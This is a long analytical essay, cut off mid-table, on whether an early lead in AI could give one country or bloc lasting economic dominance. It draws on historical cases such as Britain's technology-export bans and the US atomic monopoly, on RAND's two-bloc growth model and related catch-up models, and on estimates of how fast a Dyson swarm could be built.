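| Share of world output (%) | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 1973 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
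| Britain | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| United States | under 1 | under 1 | 2 | 9 | 19 | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| China | 25 | 22 | 33 | 17 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| India | 24 | 24 | 16 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Japan | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

Maddison's figures adjust for price differences between countries, and his figures for India cover the whole subcontinent until 1913. The early figures are rough because he had to guess income per person from very little evidence and multiply it by an uncertain population.

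China's large share of world output in 1820 reflected its population, which was more than a third of the world's. Britain produced about a sixth as much as China that year, yet defeated it in the First Opium War some twenty years later. A large share of output gives a country little power if most of that output is food for its own farmers.

### Britain tries to keep its machines

British output grew by about 2 per cent a year between 1820 and 1870, roughly twice as fast as world output, which raised Britain's share of the world total from 5 to 9 per cent.

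The government had begun trying to keep British technology at home long before then. *Industrial policy on the frontier* (Kelly and O'Rourke, 2023) traces the bans back to 1696, when England restricted exports of stocking frames, knitting machines with more than 2,000 parts. In 1719, after the French had tried to lure artisans away, Parliament forbade skilled workers to emigrate. It banned exports of tools for making cotton and linen in 1750, all textile machinery, including models and plans, in 1781, and metalworking technology in 1785.

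Smugglers hid machine parts, passed them off as pieces of something legal or bribed customs officials. An artisan who left his tools behind looked like any other workman. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester, worked for the French government for several decades, collecting samples of English products and tools and persuading experienced workmen to move to France. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* explains that foreigners who bought British machines or learned the designs often made little progress without such workmen.

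Many British industrialists opposed the bans, which lost them customers and gave other countries a reason to develop their own machines. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses Board of Trade records to show that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. Britain stopped controlling the emigration of artisans in 1824 and lifted the restrictions on machinery in 1843.

Modern export controls may work better than Britain's did. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article, attributes much of Britain's failure to its weak customs service, and notes that even foreign companies now obey American restrictions for fear of penalties. Modern technology is also harder to copy. A good mechanic could build a spinning machine from smuggled plans, but nobody could build one of ASML's machines that way.

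Britain kept its lead for several decades after it dropped the bans. *British Economic Growth and Development* dates the American lead in income per person to the start of the twentieth century. It attributes the American and German success mainly to workers leaving farms and to improvements in services, rather than to any change in their factories' productivity relative to Britain's. In some industries, though, followers did overtake Britain directly. British and French chemists made the first synthetic dyes, and German firms copied them in the 1860s. Just before the First World War, German firms and their foreign subsidiaries made 90 per cent of the world's dyes, according to Kelly and O'Rourke.

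England had taken the lead in shipping from the Dutch, partly by force. It captured more than 1,000 Dutch ships in the war of 1652–54, and from 1660 its Navigation Acts reserved much of its trade for English ships. Between 1670 and 1780 the Dutch share of Europe's merchant fleet fell from 40 to 12 per cent, while Britain's rose from 12 to 26. A navy could control ships and ports much more easily than customs officers could control the spread of artisans' knowledge.

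### Could the United States repeat Britain's rise?

Forethought puts Britain's share of world output at 1 per cent in 1500 and 8 per cent in 1900. Davidson's estimate that the American share would exceed 70 per cent after AGI assumes a similar eightfold rise. The United States now produces 25 per cent of world output, and eight times that would be 200 per cent, so Davidson instead multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's. That ratio is now 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3. The American share would then be eight-elevenths, or 73 per cent.

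Maddison's estimates support the eightfold increase, but much of it happened before Britain had many factories. If the comparison starts in 1700, Britain's output relative to the rest of the world's grew only 3.3-fold by 1870, and the same increase would give the United States 53 per cent of world output. If it starts in 1820, the increase was 1.8-fold, which would give the United States about 38 per cent.

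The result also depends on the starting share. Davidson's 25 per cent isn't adjusted for price differences between countries. Maddison's figures are, and they put the American share at 19 per cent in 2008. From there, an eightfold rise in the ratio would take the share to 65 per cent, but a 3.3-fold rise would take it to 43. Britain's history therefore doesn't show whether the United States would pass 50 per cent, even if AI helped it as much as industrialisation helped Britain.

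### Conquest and colonies

Europeans also conquered enormous territories with fairly small technical leads. In 1500, western Europe produced less than China or India. It had better ocean-going ships and guns than the peoples of the Americas, but these explain only part of its conquests there. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies, above all the Tlaxcalans, fought on his side, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population before the city fell in 1521.

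The English East India Company fought in India with armies of mostly Indian soldiers. It took Bengal first and used Bengal's taxes to pay for further conquests, so its lead compounded. By 1870 the British Empire produced about a quarter of world output, half of it in India. India's output more than doubled between 1700 and 1913, but its share of world output fell from 24 to 7 per cent because the industrial countries grew much faster.

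European governments intended to keep their colonies but lost nearly all of them in the three decades after 1945. The Second World War had left these governments poor, both superpowers opposed the old empires, and independence movements had become too strong to suppress without unacceptable losses. Colonial governments also depended on local soldiers, clerks and labourers, who could stop cooperating.

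In the comments on the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo acknowledges decolonisation but doesn't expect anything similar after an industrial explosion. He gives no reason there, but one possible reason is that a ruler with enough robots wouldn't need local people's cooperation.

Conquest lasted much longer where settlers took the land and replaced the original inhabitants. The United States and Australia broke away from Britain, but the peoples who had owned the land never got most of it back. This is the clearest historical case of a temporary advantage becoming permanent.

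### The United States after 1945

The United States produced 27 per cent of world output in 1950, almost three times as much as the Soviet Union. Its share had grown since 1820 as it expanded across a continent and took in millions of immigrants, and two world wars had damaged its competitors. Until August 1949 it was also the only country with atomic bombs.

The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning western Europe. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and the government was demobilising most of its forces. It tried to stop other countries from getting the bomb without going to war. In 1946 it proposed that an international authority control atomic energy everywhere, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused. Congress also cut off nuclear cooperation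 with other countries, including Britain, which had helped to build the bomb and tested its own in 1952.

American intelligence agencies had thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in mid-1953, so a government that planned to use its advantage just before it expired could have waited too long.

American economic policy was more generous. The United States gave western Europe money to rebuild and opened its market to Japan because it wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union. But it restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949, and its allies did the same through a joint committee, CoCom, that lasted until the 1990s.

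Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan during the Cold War are the nearest historical parallel to the American-led bloc that Davidson describes. Together they produced about 60 per cent of world output in 1950, well above his threshold, and they kept much of their best technology from their main rival, the Soviet Union. In 1973 they still produced 59 per cent. The Soviet share stayed between 9 and 10 per cent over the same period.

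The growth model would predict this result, since a majority helps a bloc pull away only when growth is superexponential, and growth in these decades was not. The Soviet Union eventually fell behind and collapsed, but probably more because of central planning than the embargo. Even with a much smaller economy, the Soviet Union had built enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

### East Asia catches up

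Japan's output grew by more than 9 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, rising from a ninth of America's to over a third. China's grew by about 7 per cent a year between 1973 and 2008, rising from a fifth of America's to almost the same size. Both countries used borrowed technology and sold Americans much of what they made with it. The United States made no serious attempt to stop either country's growth during these periods.

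Japan had been learning to do this since the nineteenth century. Kelly and O'Rourke describe how its government hired foreign engineers and teachers, and how its navy sent officers to Krupp in Germany and Armstrong in Britain in 1878 to study how they made steel for weapons. The state-owned Yawata steelworks, which opened in 1901, lost money for its first ten years. It then became central to a successful industry, partly because its engineers took their skills to other firms.

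Copying has closed less of the gap between China and the United States than China's total output suggests. Forethought reproduces a chart showing that Chinese income per person was still well under half the American level in 2022. China matched the United States in total output mainly because it has about four times as many people. India has a similar population but has copied less successfully, and its economy remains much smaller.

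### Would a thirty-year lead have been enough?

Kokotajlo claims that at several points in history, the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. His claim is about military power, which can change faster than output. He expresses the advantage in Elo ratings, which rank chess players. A player 400 points ahead should win about nine games in ten, and Kokotajlo thinks Germany in 1939 had roughly this advantage over the entire world of 1910.

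He points out that a fighter plane could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. He also argues that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others hadn't opposed it.

The German example is less convincing when we consider supplies. The economic historian Paul Bairoch's figures imply that Germany in 1938 produced only about an eighth as much as the world had in 1913. Its tanks and aircraft would have destroyed any army of 1910 that they could reach, but Germany imported most of its oil, and in 1910 it would have had to buy it from the countries it was attacking.

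Supplies mattered in the First World War too. Kelly and O'Rourke think Britain would have lost if chemical technology had decided the outcome. But the Royal Navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, which both sides used for explosives and fertiliser, so Germany had to choose between making shells and growing food. Britain could still buy nitrates from Chile and explosives from the United States. Germany was ahead only in some technologies, though, and by much less than thirty years.

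The colonial evidence is also mixed. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 with modern rifles, many of them bought from Europeans. But conquest was easiest where the defenders couldn't buy the attackers' weapons, and a country thirty years ahead of everyone else would have had no competitors who could sell such weapons to its victims. This supports Kokotajlo's claim.

He is probably right that from the mid-nineteenth century onwards, a thirty-year lead would have been enough to destroy any opposing fleet and most armies. Occupying the whole world would have been much harder, especially for a country with a few per cent of the world's population. No great power ever got thirty years ahead of all the others, so nobody can check this against a real case.

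Kokotajlo withdrew another part of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* but stood by this one, though he thought that thirty years would not have been enough for much of history before industrialisation. He was also puzzled that his model made dominance look difficult when he saw so many rapid takeovers in the past. One possible explanation is that some conquerors had advantages unrelated to a lead in ideas, as Cortés did in Mexico, where disease and local allies helped him.

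### The White House on a second Great Divergence

Historians call the period when the industrial countries pulled away from the rest the Great Divergence. White House economists asked in January 2026 whether AI could cause another one. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2026), reports that poorer countries have been catching up for the past 25 years and then compares how countries are doing in AI, but it doesn't settle the question.

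The United States leads on most measures. In 2024 its companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment, compared with $9 billion in China. In May 2025 it had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing power, though the dataset behind that figure covers 10 to 20 per cent of the total. The gap in models was much smaller. Israel, the furthest behind of the seven countries with a model among the top 200, trailed the United States by 11 months. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent of AI use, so a second divergence might leave them behind again.

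Most forecasts collected by the Council of Economic Advisers suggest that AI will raise output by 1 to 45 per cent, typically over ten years. Even if the United States gained the full 45 per cent and other countries gained nothing, its share of world output would rise only from 25 to about 33 per cent. Those forecasts assume that AI replaces only some human labour. The Council's paper leaves AGI out of its analysis, but cites a calculation by Robin Hanson in which AI that could do every human task would make the economy grow by 45 per cent a year.

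The paper also promotes the Trump administration's policies, including "global dominance through technology exports", which is nearly the opposite of what Britain tried in 1781.

### Where AI might differ

Past leads grew slowly enough for other countries to respond. British output took about 34 years to double between 1820 and 1870, so a 50-year head start would have made Britain's economy less than three times as large as that of an otherwise equal follower. If output doubled every year, an 18-month head start would have the same effect, and a four-year head start, as long as the American monopoly on atomic bombs, would make the leader's economy 16 times as large. But the head start would probably shrink if most progress was public.

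An AI leader might find it easier to keep secrets than Britain did. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argues that Britain failed because spies had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it, whereas an AI company might only have to protect its discoveries for months. AI systems also can't emigrate as artisans did. But France had to recruit its English workmen one at a time, while a thief who copied a model's weights would get a whole workforce at once if he had the chips to run it. And a leader that wanted to outgrow the world would eventually have to use its discoveries in factories, where it would face many of the same leaks as Britain.

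The biggest difference from past leads is that AI labour can be copied. Britain never had enough people to run its empire without Indian soldiers and clerks, and the United States couldn't stop China, with four times its population, from matching its output. A leader with AI and robots could add workers as fast as it could build them and send them to places where nobody lives. Its rivals could do the same once they had comparable AI, but a large population would no longer help them catch up.

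## What does formal modelling of two rival blocs find?

In February 2026, Tobias Sytsma of RAND published a mathematical model of two blocs, a leader and a follower, competing in AGI. He wanted to know when an early lead fades, as Britain's did, and when it compounds.

Sytsma calls a compounding lead a *decisive economic advantage*. A leader has one when economic feedback keeps widening the gap and no policy open to the follower could restore the balance in time to matter. The term refers to where the gap is heading, so a bloc only 10 per cent richer than its rival could have one, and a bloc ten times richer might not. It is a weaker idea than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because Sytsma doesn't assume that the richer bloc could coerce the poorer one or that its advantage would last for ever.

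### Technology, deployment and hardware

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, x, is how much more productive each worker or AI system is in the leading bloc. The deployment gap, z, is how much more AI labour that bloc uses. The hardware gap, h, covers the chips, data centres and power needed to run AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

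Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the income gap, and the other symbols are parameters that RAND varied in its simulations.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
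| λz | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The most important parameter is λx. If it is negative, the follower copies fast enough to narrow the technology gap. At λx = −0.14, copying alone would halve the gap about every five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy, as in an intelligence explosion.

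The leader also learns from using AI, but only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so the first equation contains the smaller of z and h. In the second equation, better technology encourages wider deployment, and a hardware shortage limits it. In the third, the leader spends part of its extra income on hardware while the follower gradually builds its own.

Income depends on ordinary capital too, such as factories. If k is the capital gap, then

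y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

with h in place of z when hardware is short. If investors respond at once to higher productivity, k rises to x + z, and y equals x + z as well. If they respond slowly, k makes up only 7 to 12 per cent of its distance from y each year. Slow investment delays the income gap. But when hardware is plentiful, it can't change whether the gap eventually grows, because capital doesn't appear in the equations for technology and deployment.

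### When the lead grows without a head start

The head starts fade, so the long-run outcome depends on feedback. If λx is positive, the technology gap widens by itself and widens the income gap too. If λx is negative, the lead can still grow if two of the gaps widen each other.

When hardware is plentiful, deploying AI provides experience that improves the technology, and better technology encourages more deployment. RAND calls this loop the development flywheel.

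Suppose the leader has a deployment gap of z. This adds βz a year to the technology gap, which rises until copying removes as much as learning adds, at x = βz/|λx|. A technology gap of that size can support a deployment gap of ρx/|λz|, which equals βρz/(λxλz). If that is more than the original z, both gaps keep growing. The lead therefore grows when

βρ > λxλz

Both λx and λz are negative here, so their product is positive.

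When hardware is short, extra deployment plans achieve nothing until the leader buys more chips and power. The loop then runs through income: better technology raises income, income pays for hardware, and running more AI improves the technology. If investment is fast, y equals x + h, and the hardware equation becomes dh/dt = μx + (λh + μ)h once the head start has faded. The same reasoning as before shows that the lead grows when

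βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The right side includes μ because a hardware lead raises income directly, and some of that income buys more hardware. A shortage can therefore protect a rich leader, since the follower can't afford to build as much.

### One set of numbers, two outcomes

In RAND's "stable gap" example, all three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. If hardware were plentiful, the lead would grow, because βρ (0.08) is larger than λxλz (0.0225). A leader that started 20 per cent richer than its rival would be roughly 14 times as rich after 20 years.

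With these numbers, though, the leader's deployment would outgrow its hardware almost immediately. The hardware condition then applies, and the lead shrinks because βμ (0.01) is less than λx(λh + μ) (0.015). The logarithmic gap eventually halves only about every 32 years, and the same leader would still be about 14 per cent richer after 20 years.

For the lead to grow despite the shortage, μ would have to exceed about 0.064. RAND roughly equates μ with the share of GDP that a bloc puts into AI infrastructure. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* cites an estimate that the five largest cloud companies will spend $1.09 trillion in 2027. That is roughly 3.5 per cent of American GDP, a little over half of what this example requires. The threshold would be lower if the leader learned more from each AI system it ran, but nobody has measured how much it learns this way.

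### The simulations

RAND ran the model 4,000 times, each time drawing the parameters at random from their ranges, with every value equally likely. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months before it began to fade. An average three-month head start would put the leader about 13 per cent ahead in each of technology, deployment and hardware, before any feedback.

| Head start | Lead shrinks, fast investment | Lead shrinks, slow investment | Hundredfold income gap by year 20, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap by year 20, slow investment |
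|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead shrank, because this depends on the feedback parameters. It mainly changed how far the leader had advanced by year 20.

A leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than its rival to become a hundred times richer than its rival in 20 years. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, one year's spending would equal ten years of the rival's entire output.

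Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive λx. The hardware loop produced 80 of the others. The flywheel produced only two, because growing deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage. According to RAND, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

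In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached a hundredfold gap. After 20 years, the leader in these runs was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. RAND counts these leads as decisive economic advantages, but that is a loose use of "decisive", because a follower with about three-quarters of its rival's income would still have plenty of options.

### What the follower could do

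RAND then reran the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap, letting the follower act once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs for new infrastructure. This slows the leader's research as well as its deployment. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower and its partners use technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

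| Policy | Hundredfold gap averted, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap averted, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial worked well against the hardware loop because it weakened several links at once. It usually failed against self-reinforcing technology, and when it did, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average.

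That failure is partly due to RAND's assumption that strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. A λx of 0.3 then becomes 0.24, and the technology gap keeps widening by itself. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would do much better, but nobody knows whether any real policy could lower it that much.

The follower's power to deny the leader anything is also an assumption. A bloc with a fifth of its rival's income would have to control something the rival couldn't replace, such as ASML's machines, and withhold it without suffering retaliation, which the model leaves out. If it could do that, the leader's advantage would not yet be decisive by RAND's definition.

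RAND concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but its results support this less clearly than it suggests. In runs with self-reinforcing technology, strong denial averted the hundredfold gap about 25 per cent of the time when it began early, roughly twice as often as when it began at a fivefold gap. But when denial began at a fivefold gap, strong denial worked almost four times as often as weak denial. In the other runs, strong denial worked about equally well from any of the earlier starting points. A follower would therefore do best to act both early and forcefully, and would struggle to make up for weak measures by starting sooner.

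### Why the percentages are not probabilities

About half of the runs reached a hundredfold gap, but this doesn't mean that the chance of one is 50 per cent. RAND drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of the draws were positive. The lead grows in this model whenever λx is positive, whatever the other parameters are, so this range guaranteed that most runs would diverge.

The results depended heavily on whether technology was self-reinforcing. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had self-reinforcing technology, and 1,942 of these, or 78 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 reached that gap, or about 5 per cent, and the lead shrank in more than half. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a 20 per cent chance, but otherwise accepted RAND's ranges, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20 per cent.

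The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. RAND starts from an estimate that AI software becomes four times as efficient each year. It then assumes that automated research would make the leader's progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain after copying. Together, these figures give about 0.5 a year.

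However, the technology gap would grow by 0.5 each year, whatever its size, while only the leader had automated research. In the equations, a fixed yearly amount belongs in φ, but RAND uses 0.5 for λx, which is multiplied by the gap. This matters because a fixed addition doesn't compound. If φ were 0.5 and λx were −0.15, the technology gap would level off at about 28 to one without other feedback, and it would shrink once the follower automated its research.

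The equations also give absurd results when λx is high. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so when the gap grows exponentially, the ratio grows far faster than exponentially. With λx at 0.5, a 10 per cent technology lead becomes a hundredfold lead in about eight years. After 20 years the ratio has more than 900 digits.

RAND acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but stay finite. For example, if λx started at 0.1 and fell by 0.02 each time the technology ratio doubled, it would reach zero after five doublings. Without other feedback, the leader's technology would end up 32 times as good as the follower's, which could still be enough to dominate.

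RAND's assumption that AI can perfectly replace human workers matters less. If people remained important, additional AI would raise output by less, and the income gap would usually respond more slowly to a gap in AI deployment, but RAND finds that a decisive economic advantage could still arise. Its model leaves out alliances, wars and natural resources, and assumes that AI systems do what their owners want.

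### Is the technology gap reinforcing itself?

Past AI leads have looked short-lived. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that they erode much faster than advocates of an arms race admit, and cites DeepSeek, which matched OpenAI's o1 for a small fraction of the training cost. This is evidence for a negative λx, at least for the period before AI did much of the research.

The record since then is less clear. Chinese models have stayed a few months behind while progress has probably sped up, so the technology gap may have grown. But America's greater computing power could explain that, so it doesn't show that being ahead helps America pull further ahead.

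A follower that catches up in AI models can still fall behind in infrastructure and deployment, but in RAND's simulations this rarely led to a hundredfold gap.

### Models in which the gap stops growing

Coefficient Giving's analysis of poorer countries rests on a model in which the follower gets the same boost to growth as the leader, but some years later. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, derives the result. Let B be the eventual increase in the annual growth rate and D the delay. Once both economies have received the full boost, the delay leaves the follower poorer by a factor of

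e^(BD)

Once the delay ends, the gap stops growing. With a growth boost of 16 percentage points, a ten-year delay produces the fivefold gap in Coefficient Giving's analysis. A hundredfold gap would take a delay of about 29 years with the same boost. If the boost eventually fades, the gap closes. The gap can grow without limit only if growth keeps accelerating.

Latham-Proença assumes that a larger gap doesn't lengthen the delay. In RAND's model it could, because a poorer follower can afford less hardware. But RAND models only the differences between the blocs, not how fast either grows, so a hundredfold gap in its results could mean that the follower is decades behind, or only months behind if the world is growing extremely fast.

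Copying limits the gap in a model that the economist Li Gan built to study agreements to pause AI. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that the follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and also closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap each month by copying. If the leader advances at a constant speed ν, the gap settles at

(ν − a)/δ

This has the same form as RAND's technology equation with a negative λx, no learning from deployment, and a head start that never fades. A leader that stayed better at research would keep a lead, but the lead would stop growing. If the leader's research accelerated, ν would rise and the lead would settle at a higher level.

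In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by copying. If the leader stopped, the follower would need a year to catch up, because it would have less and less left to copy. In another run, the leader pauses for three years and the follower overtakes it. The leader still reaches the final stage of AI first, because the follower no longer has anyone to copy and its own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be at the same point. These figures come from a scenario, not measurements, but they show how a follower could catch up without becoming an equal competitor.

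*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), which simulates the American and Chinese economies, suggests that greater automation could help the trailing country. In the simulation, the United States keeps a stable lead as long as AI only assists human workers. Once AI agents produce goods and services by themselves, output depends mainly on how many agents each country has and how capable they are, and China gains ground because it adds agents quickly. China would need enough chips to run them, so this projected growth in agents looks optimistic while Huawei remains so far behind Nvidia.

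### Trade and other countries

Economists who include trade generally find smaller or less permanent gaps, but they assume much weaker AI. *AI meets trade*, an OECD working paper, estimates that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per person, depending on the country. Countries that adopt AI late still gain from cheaper imports, but they need to adopt it themselves to stay competitive. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, expect AI to create a gap between countries that is temporary but could last a long time. In their model, poorer countries adopt AI later and at first face a higher cost of capital.

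Countries outside the two blocs could also change the result. *AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) finds that economies that keep trading with several partners can do better than they would have if the world had not split into blocs, which would give them a reason to resist joining either side. A leader with less than half of world output needs to keep the others from trading as one bloc against it, so the choice these countries make could matter as much as any parameter in a two-bloc model.

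## Would the first to build industry in space take nearly all of it?

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of that, and people use about a ten-thousandth as much energy as Earth intercepts. An economy that captured all the Sun's output would have roughly 19 trillion times as much energy as the world uses today.

In the Forethought essay, Davidson argues that a country could come to dominate by seizing unclaimed resources, such as the high seas and, above all, solar energy in space. One of his two claims about this is much easier to defend than the other.

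The easier claim to defend is that taking space resources could make an existing lead permanent. Suppose better technology had given the United States 90 per cent of world output. Once technology stopped improving, other countries would catch up technologically by copying, and output would then depend on how much energy and material each country controlled. If the United States had taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources by then, its rivals would share the remaining 10 per cent. That 90 per cent would only match its share of world output, so it would need no special advantage in space to take it.

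It is harder to argue that a country could use space to increase its share, for instance from 60 per cent to more than 90. Taking resources in proportion to its output wouldn't increase its share, and other countries would have good reason to resist if they saw they were about to become powerless. Davidson suggests that the United States might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, or that the first country to arrive might have an advantage large enough to take nearly everything. He finds such a winner-takes-all contest plausible but doesn't try to settle the question, which depends largely on how fast machines in space could multiply.

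### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known construction plan is in *Eternity in six hours*, where Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) set out to show that a civilisation like ours could send probes to other galaxies. To power the launches, they proposed a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Most of each collector would be a thin mirror that focused sunlight on a heat engine or solar cell.

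They chose Mercury as the source of material because it is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Its mass is 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. Half of that, made into mirrors, would cover a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance with 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equal to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

Construction would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They would power mining machines and electromagnetic launchers, which would throw material into space. Factories would turn the material into collectors, and these would beam energy back to Mercury to lift more material. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that:

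- the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as usable energy
- a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material, at about nine megajoules per kilogram
- half of the material is suitable for collectors
- it takes five years to turn material into working collectors in the right orbits.

On these assumptions, one square kilometre of collectors could lift about a million tonnes of material a year, enough for 136 square kilometres of new collectors. Collectors enter service five years after their material is lifted, but the swarm can double much faster than that because each collector lifts enough for so many more. Once growth is steady, the swarm five years ago was about 1/140 of its present size. It was lifting enough each year for 136 times its own area, so today's swarm is growing at a rate of nearly 100 per cent a year. With compounding, it doubles about every eight months.

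Growing from the first square kilometre to a full swarm would take about 55 doublings, or 275 years at five years per doubling. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. A swarm that doubles every eight months grows 64-fold in four years, so less than 2 per cent of the final swarm would exist when those four years began.

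If factories took one year instead of five to make the collectors, the same assumptions would give a doubling time of about ten weeks, and the job would take roughly a decade.

The 31 years begin only when fully automatic mines and factories exist. The plan shows what physics might permit but gives no date. It assumes that people can eventually automate any task, and it allows up to a few thousand years for AI and self-copying machines to arrive.

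### Heat, material and machine parts

Towards the end of the plan, a large share of the Sun's output would go to Mercury. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all that energy turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant solid melts at about 4,000 kelvin. Even if the launchers could work at 4,000 kelvin, removing the whole planet at the maximum rate would take about 50 years. At 2,000 kelvin, around the melting point of Mercury's rock and iron, it would take about 850 years.

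Lighter collectors would avoid most of this problem. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest mirrors made of film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. If the film were iron, the amount needed to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh a thousandth as much as Mercury. At 2,000 kelvin, the launchers could lift that much in about a year and a half. If the struts and engines made the swarm ten times heavier, it would take about 14 years.

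A swarm that light might not need Mercury. The asteroid belt contains less than 1 per cent of Mercury's mass, but seven times the mass of the film. Asteroids also have weak gravity and plenty of surface to radiate heat from. Jordan Stone, who works on how AI progress will affect activity in space, considers asteroids the most plausible source. He expects a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years. When a reader asked about that range, he said it was his subjective opinion, and that he had experimented with Armstrong and Sandberg's model but hadn't published the work.

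Ordinary solar cells would make the job harder. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) designs a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, where the cells would stay cool enough to work well. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, more than the mass of Mercury's silicate rock, and would produce only 4 per cent of the Sun's power. He puts it beyond Earth's orbit partly because a complete swarm closer in would make Earth uninhabitable, though even his design would warm Earth by almost 3 degrees.

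Some other estimates are much slower. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes building a swarm from Mars, starting in the late 2030s and meeting Earth's energy needs by 2090. Its target is the world's energy use in 2019, or one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. It also predicted that a large spacecraft would land on Mars in 2024, which didn't happen. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) says that construction would probably take much longer than 1,000 years, but that is for a swarm as massive as Jupiter, about 6,000 times the mass of Mercury. These estimates are for such different projects that they are little help in judging whether Armstrong and Sandberg's is too fast.

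The most serious doubt is whether machines in space could make all their own parts. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) expects robots to set up solar arrays, tanks and imported reactors well before they can manufacture the working components inside them. It treats growth that relies on such imports as a useful intermediate stage. But imports couldn't sustain growth for long. If a swarm made from half of Mercury imported a millionth of its mass from Earth, it would need 165 trillion tonnes of parts, whereas rockets carried about 2,000 tonnes of payload into orbit in 2024.

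As long as space industry depends on imported parts, it can grow only as fast as factories on Earth can supply them. The country with the most factories would then grow fastest in space, and a head start there would count for little. A head start would matter more once someone's machines in space could make everything they need, including chips and precision bearings, because their growth would no longer depend on factories on Earth.

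### What a head start is worth

Suppose two rivals have reached that stage, and both draw on the same stock of material and double at the same rate until it runs out. If one starts a year earlier with the same equipment, the rule for converting a time lead into a size lead gives its final share.

| Doubling time | Leader's share after a one-year head start | Head start needed to turn a 60–40 split into 90–10 |
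|---|---|---|
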